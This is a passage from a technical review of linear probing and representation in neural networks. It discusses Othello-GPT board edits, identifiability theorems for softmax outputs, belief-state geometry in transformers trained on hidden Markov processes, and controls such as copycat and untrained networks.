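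In the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the first one where probes got the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked at this stage, with errors of 0.11 compared with 1.99 without the edit. They explain this by proposing that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, so it may use more variables than the task requires.

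### Do successful edits pick out one description?

The two ways of flipping a disc, one based on colours and the other on owners, have almost the same error rate because they make the same change to the board. Neither experiment changes whose turn it is, so turning a black disc white also changes its owner. Both teams checked the predictions against the same altered board, so a successful edit can't show whether the network works with colours or owners.

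In Harding's terms, a researcher who edits a disc's owner should leave every other property unchanged, including its colour. But changing the owner requires changing the colour or the turn. Harding allows for cases in which no experiment can change one property while holding another fixed, and says that it may then be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the network represents.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Researchers testing whether a brain response represents the ripeness of apples could mistake a response to redness for one to ripeness if their ripe apples are usually red. They can separate the two features by using apples that can be ripe while still green. The equivalent in Othello is to include both players' turns, because "black" and "mine" are the same label on black's turns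 alone.

Once both players' turns are included, the form of the edit is more informative than its success. Nanda and colleagues turn an opponent's disc into the current player's own by adding the same vector on every move. To turn a white disc black, they would have to add that vector on black's turns and subtract it on white's. Li and colleagues avoided this problem because they computed a new adjustment for each activation. A single vector that works on every turn is evidence that the network stores whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, and stores this linearly. The form matters because, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, edits through an unrestricted nonlinear map can succeed for almost any proposed variable.

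The network's attention heads are also evidence that it tracks owners rather than colours. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Each of these heads therefore alternates between black's moves and white's as the game proceeds. A network that tracked colours would be more likely to have heads that always attend to black's moves.

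A further experiment could change only the network's record of whose turn it is. If later layers directly use a record of who owns each disc, the predicted moves should stay the same. If they instead combine a record of each disc's colour with the turn, the network should predict the opponent's moves.

### Readers that are not linear

The network version of the proposal is strongest for a single weighted sum, but a layer does more with its input than take weighted sums. If an activation stores the owner of a disc and the turn, the next layer needs only one neuron per disc to compute the colour, and the layer after that can read it linearly. A test of whether later layers can read a variable therefore has to specify how many layers later, and the colour would fail the test at one layer and pass it at the next.

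Attention heads also multiply queries by keys to determine which tokens to attend to. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not hold for features that work through this kind of nonlinear gating. Most transformers also rescale the activation before each layer reads it, by an amount that depends on the whole activation. Rescaling doesn't change which of several weighted sums is largest, so it matters little when the feature is a class. But when the feature is a number, such as a date, the next layer receives a somewhat different quantity from the one a probe reads.

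Baker and colleagues conclude that linear decoding can be both too strict and too lax as a test of whether information is in a usable format. It can be too strict because single neurons in the brain can compute nonlinear functions, so a brain area may use information that a linear decoder misses. It can be too lax because neurons connect to only some of their neighbours, so no actual neuron may be able to compute a weighted sum over the whole population. Like Xu and colleagues, they use encryption as a comparison, since an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone with the key. On this view, we can't judge the format of an activation without knowing what reads it.

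The small networks with onion representations used a nonlinear key, marking a symbol's position by the scale of its vector. It is less clear how often this happens in large models. Geiger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation carried a variable that the model uses. That is some support for linear targets in such models, but most of the studies they cite searched only with linear maps, which are unlikely to find a counterexample.

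### When the task is to predict all text

Othello-GPT has one narrow task with exact rules, but a language model has to predict the next token in any text, and almost any fact can affect that. In a newspaper column about an Othello match, the next word may be "Black" or "White", so the model needs the colours of the discs. If the same text then lists legal moves, the model needs to represent which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Both colour and ownership are relevant to the task, so relevance can't determine which should be linearly encoded.

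Researchers can respond by choosing a narrower task, as Harding does deliberately. This makes the claims testable but relative to the chosen task. A model might then represent owners for one set of prompts and colours for another. Baker and colleagues note that there is no comprehensive mathematical theory of collections of tasks that could combine such results. According to Geiger and colleagues, even a single named task is usually open-ended, and researchers have only a partial description of what belongs to it.

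Saurez and colleagues propose a way to take the variables from the model itself. They argue that if "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" share a feature, the activation for the word "France" gives that feature's direction without labelled examples. They tested this in Llama 3 8B on sentences that describe something without naming it. The method picked the correct country out of five 83% of the time and the correct emotion out of six 52% of the time. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best attention head for each task.

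This removes the need to fit a probe to labels, but the researcher still chooses which words to compare. It also works only for variables that have a word in the model's vocabulary. Othello-GPT's vocabulary consists of 60 squares, so it has no token for "mine".

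## Can theory say in advance which target should be linear?

A researcher can also derive the target from an account of how the network learned, before fitting any probe. The probe then tests only that target, which leaves no other recodings to try. This works only if something about the training singles out a particular set of variables, which the training data alone can't do.

### Data alone do not fix the variables

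Suppose an unknown nonlinear function generates every example in a dataset from two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂, which are independent and standard normal. We can rotate each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin to get a new pair of numbers. This twist is invertible and preserves areas, and it moves each point along a circle on which the original density is constant, so the new pair has the same distribution as the original. A second nonlinear function, which undoes the twist and then applies the first function, generates the same dataset from the new pair.

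No amount of data can show which pair of hidden variables was the real one, although each pair is a nonlinear function of the other. Nonlinear independent component analysis is the task of recovering independent hidden variables from such a mixture. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that it has many solutions like these unless one adds assumptions, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites them when it calls the nonlinear problem intractable. These assumptions can be about the network's design, its training or how the data arose.

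### What a softmax output makes linear

Most classifiers and language models end with the same step, and that step does single out a target. Let h be the activation that the output layer reads, and let w be a weight vector, one for each token. The probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(wᵢ·h) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(wⱼ·h) over all tokens j, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This function is the softmax. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens gives

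p(i) / p(j) = exp(wᵢ·h) / exp(wⱼ·h)

because Z is the same for both and cancels. Taking natural logarithms then gives

log(p(i) / p(j)) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h

The left side is the log-odds of token i against token j. The right side is a weighted sum of the entries of h with fixed weights, so a linear probe recovers the log-odds exactly.

The same is not true of the probability. Suppose there are two tokens, the activation is a single number, and the two weights differ by 1:

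| h | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Each step adds 2 to the log-odds but less and less to the probability. The best linear probe for the probability has an R² of 0.95 if h is spread evenly between −5 and 5, and 0.88 if the range is −10 to 10. With more than two tokens, a token's log-probability isn't linear in h either, because it equals wᵢ·h − log Z, and log Z depends nonlinearly on h.

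The derivation gives the log-odds as the recoding before anyone has seen a score. Without it, a researcher who got 0.88 for the probability and then switched to the log-odds might seem to be trying recodings until one scored well.

The result concerns the network's own predictions, so it holds for every network with this output step, including an untrained one. We therefore learn little from it about what a network has learned. The claim that the activation linearly encodes the true log-odds can be false, since it follows only to the extent that the network predicts well.

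### What models with the same predictions share

Two networks can make identical predictions and still have different activations. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021) proved that, under certain conditions, the last activations of two such networks differ only by an invertible linear map.

The proof starts from the log-odds. Let the first network have activation h and weight vectors w, and the second h′ and w′. Equal predictions mean equal log-odds, so

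(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h = (w′ᵢ − w′ⱼ)·h′

for every pair of tokens. If the activations have M entries, take M pairs and stack the equations:

Lh = L′h′

where the rows of L and L′ are the differences between weight vectors. If both matrices are invertible, then h′ = Ah with A = L′⁻¹L, and A is the same for every input. The activations are then linearly identifiable, which means that the data and the model family fix them up to an invertible linear map.

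Linear readouts remain linear under any such map, so a target that is linear in the last layer of one network is linear in the last layer of every other network that meets the conditions and makes the same predictions. The theorem doesn't identify which targets are linear, but it implies that, among these networks, the answer can't depend on chance differences between training runs.

Both matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models with large vocabularies easily meet this condition. Othello-GPT doesn't, because it has 60 tokens and 512 activation entries. The theorem also assumes exactly equal predictions. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained networks came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

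Marconato, Weichwald and colleagues (*All or None*, 2024) removed the condition on the number of outputs and allowed the two networks' activations to differ in dimension. They proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their activations that affect the output match up to an invertible linear map. Under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none. In one of their examples, the researcher adds the question "Is the text written in English?" to each text, and a linear probe separates texts whose most likely answer is "yes" from those whose most likely answer is "no".

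The theorem does not constrain the rest of the activation. In Othello-GPT's last layer, the differences between 60 weight vectors span at most 59 of the 512 dimensions. A probe that uses the other dimensions might therefore succeed on one network and fail on another that predicts exactly the same moves.

### Where the linearity comes from

To name a target, a theory has to say something about the source of the data. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that each example has hidden variables z and that the true probabilities of its labels are a softmax of W\*z, for some fixed matrix W\*. They let n′ be the rank of W\*, the number of independent combinations of the hidden variables that affect the labels. If the activation has at least n′ entries, then every network with the lowest possible loss satisfies

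h = Az + (a remainder that the output layer ignores)

for some matrix A. The remainder can be any function of z, including a very nonlinear one.

The lowest possible loss requires the network's probabilities, and so its log-odds, to equal the true ones. The network's log-odds are linear in h and the true ones are assumed to be linear in z, so the part of h that the output layer reads must be linear in z. The linearity therefore comes from the assumption about the data. If z satisfies this assumption, its cube generally doesn't, so the theory does distinguish between the two. But using the theory requires knowing which real-world variables the true log-odds are linear in, which is hard for a photograph or a novel.

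Zhou and Klindt also prove that if the activation has fewer than n′ entries, the best network is generically nonlinear in z. They tested this with n′ = 8 and activations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 entries. With fewer than 8 entries, a nonlinear network fitted the true probabilities better than a linear one. With 8 or more, both fitted them almost perfectly. Nobody knows how many independent combinations the true next-token probabilities of English require. If that number is larger than the number of entries in a language model's activations, this theory predicts that the best model encodes the variables nonlinearly.

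In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) instead assume that text reflects a set of yes/no concepts. A context fixes some of them and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word is royal but leaves the gender open. The next token then settles every concept.

The words "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. Their log-odds are h·Δ, where h is the model's final activation and Δ is the difference between the two words' weight vectors. If, in every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" and of "man" against "woman" both equal the overall log-odds of the two genders, then h is perpendicular to the difference between the two pairs' Δs in all those contexts. The two Δs are therefore equal within the span of those activations, which makes gender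 a constant offset there between weight vectors instead of activations.

The log-odds match in this way if the concepts are statistically independent, but real concepts often aren't. Jiang and colleagues call the independence condition restrictive and prove a second result that doesn't need it. For a simplified part of the loss, in which the contexts do fix the concept, gradient descent gradually makes all the differences for that concept parallel.

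This model even gives a way to choose between the two descriptions of an Othello board. In it, a context that fixes no concept must leave all concepts at their overall probabilities. If some contexts reveal a disc's colour but not whose turn it is, colour and turn can both be concepts. "Mine or theirs" and turn can't both be, because such a context fixes neither of them but makes each determine the other. If the contexts instead reveal who owns the disc but not whose turn it is, "mine or theirs" and turn can both be concepts, but colour and turn can't. The choice therefore depends on an assumption about which facts texts tend to reveal together.

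### Earlier layers and unfinished training

The softmax derivation and the theorems about equal predictions cover only the activation that the output layer reads. They don't apply to the middle layers, where researchers often probe and where nonlinear steps lie between the activation and the output. Klindt and colleagues concede that assuming a data-generating process is "somewhat controversial", but they argue that a similar theory works if the features are instead functions of the data.

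Several results also describe only the end of ideal training. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measured how parallel the differences for one concept are, using the cosine of the angle between them. In an image network trained on coloured shapes, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1, the value the idealised theories predict.

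They then solved a small linear network exactly, for two concepts, shape and colour. The hidden layer's final cosine is

(1 − √(ab)) / (1 + √(ab))

where a measures how strongly the inputs vary with the exclusive-or of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and b measures the same for the training targets. If either is zero, the cosine is 1. If both are 1/4, it is 0.6. The formula thus predicts in advance how consistent a concept's direction will be, but only for a network much simpler than a transformer.

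### Beliefs about a hidden state

The most detailed predictions come from computational mechanics, a theory of the information needed to predict a process as well as possible. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, applied it to transformers they trained on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model is in one of several hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a state according to fixed probabilities. A reader who sees only the tokens can't know the state but can assign a probability to each possible one, and the list of these probabilities is the belief state.

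In one of their examples, the process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The hidden state is the place in this cycle. Bayes's rule gives the following beliefs for a reader who starts at an unknown place:

| Tokens so far | Belief that 0, 1 or the random bit comes next | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
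| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it. A network that learns only to predict the next token still has to distinguish them, because it needs the distinction to make its prediction one step later.

The theory also specifies how to represent the belief state. The probability of any future string of tokens is a weighted sum of the entries of the belief state, with weights that depend only on the string. Cubes or logarithms of the beliefs don't have this property. Many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, with different belief states. If none of their entries is redundant, an invertible linear map turns one version into another, because each version is a linear function of the probabilities of future strings. The choice of version therefore doesn't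 affect whether a linear probe can recover the belief state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) similarly describes belief states as the unique minimal basis for prediction unless the hidden Markov model is redundant.

Shai and colleagues tested this on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A reader's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs a reader can reach form a fractal in that triangle, and a linear probe on the 64 entries of the trained network's final activation reproduced it. This result was not guaranteed, because a hand-built transformer solves another of the test processes perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. The theory therefore specifies the target, but that the network encodes it linearly is an experimental finding.

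This target differs from the one from the softmax, but an activation with 64 entries has room for both. In Mess3, the beliefs are linear functions of the next-token probabilities, while the softmax makes the log-odds linear. A layout with only two dimensions can't make both the beliefs and the log-odds exactly linear. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes recover the beliefs, the next-token probabilities and their logarithms about equally well, and suggests that the networks compute the logarithms from the beliefs.

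### Testing one theoretical target against another

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, studied processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. One of these processes has a compact description that uses the mathematics of a single quantum bit, although the networks were ordinary ones. The paper makes the kind of comparison needed to address the triviality objection, between beliefs from this description and beliefs from a conventional approximation that looks back only three tokens. After the best linear fit, the similarities between pairs of activations matched those between the compact beliefs with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for the approximation.

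Sometimes the theory supplies two candidates. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional belief state. A network could represent one joint belief about all five, which varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or a separate belief about each, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. The separate beliefs are sums of entries of the joint one, so a linear probe would find them in either case. The researchers therefore also counted the dimensions the activations used. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variation, compared with the 135 that the joint belief would have needed. When the processes were made slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs lost information, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and used more dimensions later.

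Knowing the architecture can also refine the prediction. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) adjusted the equations of optimal prediction to account for what attention heads can compute. They could then predict both the heads' attention patterns and the geometry of the activations.

The approach is harder to apply to Othello. A reader who has seen all the moves knows the position exactly, so a belief state over positions has a 1 for the actual position and a 0 for every other. Any property of the position, whether the colour of a disc, its owner or something contrived, is then a sum of entries of the belief state. All such properties are therefore linear in the full belief state, which gives no reason to prefer one. Shai and colleagues note that for board games and natural language the belief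 state would have more dimensions than the activation, so a network would have to compress it. They leave open which information the compression keeps, and the choice between colour and owner depends on this.

### Controls

Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and found the fractal in the other 80%. The fractal appeared gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same shuffle, because success on new inputs isn't enough by itself.

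A shuffle can't detect whether a probe is reading something simpler that determines the beliefs. The most likely candidate is the next-token prediction. Balcells and colleagues point out that no linear probe can tell the two apart for Mess3, because each is a linear function of the other. Other processes allow a test. In one process, every third bit is the exclusive-or of the two random bits before it. The distances between the network's encoded beliefs matched the distances between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Although the theory had specified the target, it had not specified the layer, and the probe succeeded only on the activations of all layers joined together.

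Balcells and colleagues ran the test on six openly released language models. They prompted each one with 20,000 tokens from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed themselves so that the processes were unlikely to have appeared in the training data. The best layer's R² for the beliefs was between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, this was higher than the R² from predicting the beliefs linearly from the true next-token probabilities.

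The high scores partly reflect something else, though, because the R² for beliefs computed from the latest tokens also stayed surprisingly high for most families on sequences whose tokens were independent or depended only on the previous token. The gap in R² between these sequences and the real ones is more informative than the R² on the real ones alone.

They also replaced the encoded belief with another in the later layers, which moved the model's predictions toward those that fit the new belief. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. But the next-token prediction is a linear function of the belief, so the part of the belief that determines this prediction could account for the change in the output.

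*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable with eight states in otherwise natural-looking text, a setting closer to real language. A linear probe recovered an ideal reader's beliefs about the variable from the trained model. A control model exposed to the eight states as often as the trained model could also estimate the current state after enough tokens, because by then the text contains enough evidence to identify it.

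### When a copy of the input passes the test

In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) show that a network can pass a linear test for a target chosen from theory without computing anything. Their networks estimated a hidden quantity, z, from the spike counts of two groups of 50 simulated neurons, a task called cue combination. The target was the logarithm of the probability of each value of z given the spikes. As a control, they built a "copycat" network whose hidden layer copies its input.

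The copycat passes because the target is already linear in the input. Each neuron k fires at a rate proportional to fₖ(z), and its count nₖ follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model of random counts. The logarithm of the probability of that count is nₖ log fₖ(z) minus the firing rate, plus terms that don't depend on z. If the neurons cover the range of z evenly, their rates add up to almost the same total for every z, so the total doesn't affect the comparison between values of z. What remains is

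n₁ log f₁(z) + n₂ log f₂(z) + …

which is a weighted sum of the spike counts, with fixed weights for each z. The theory chose the target correctly, and a linear probe recovers it from raw data.

On a harder task, estimating the sum of two hidden quantities, the copycat's activations were less linear than those of an ideal code, and the trained network's fell in between. But training did not significantly reduce the gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Kalburge and Lengyel propose a stricter standard, which also requires that a probe cannot recover the input from the activations. None of their trained networks met it. For networks that keep the input for other uses, they allow a weaker standard, which only requires the target to be available in a linear subspace, but the copycat also meets this standard in cue combination.

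For a language model, the closest equivalent of a copycat is a linear probe on the latest tokens themselves. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) ran this control on small transformers trained on a process with four hidden states, and also probed untrained copies of the networks. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the decoded beliefs and the true ones, where lower is better.

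| How much the tokens reveal about the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| much | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| some | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| little | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The trained networks predicted tokens almost as well as possible, and the probe's R² for their beliefs was between 0.78 and 0.93. But the probe did not do reliably better on trained networks than on untrained ones, and probing four tokens without any network worked as well or better. Riechers and colleagues, by contrast, got poor fits from untrained networks on all three of their processes. The difference probably lies in the processes. If the last few tokens contain nearly all the information about the hidden state, the probe can easily read the beliefs from an untrained network that passes those tokens along. The fractal of Mess3 depends on longer histories,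 so the probe has to find something that the network learned to compute.
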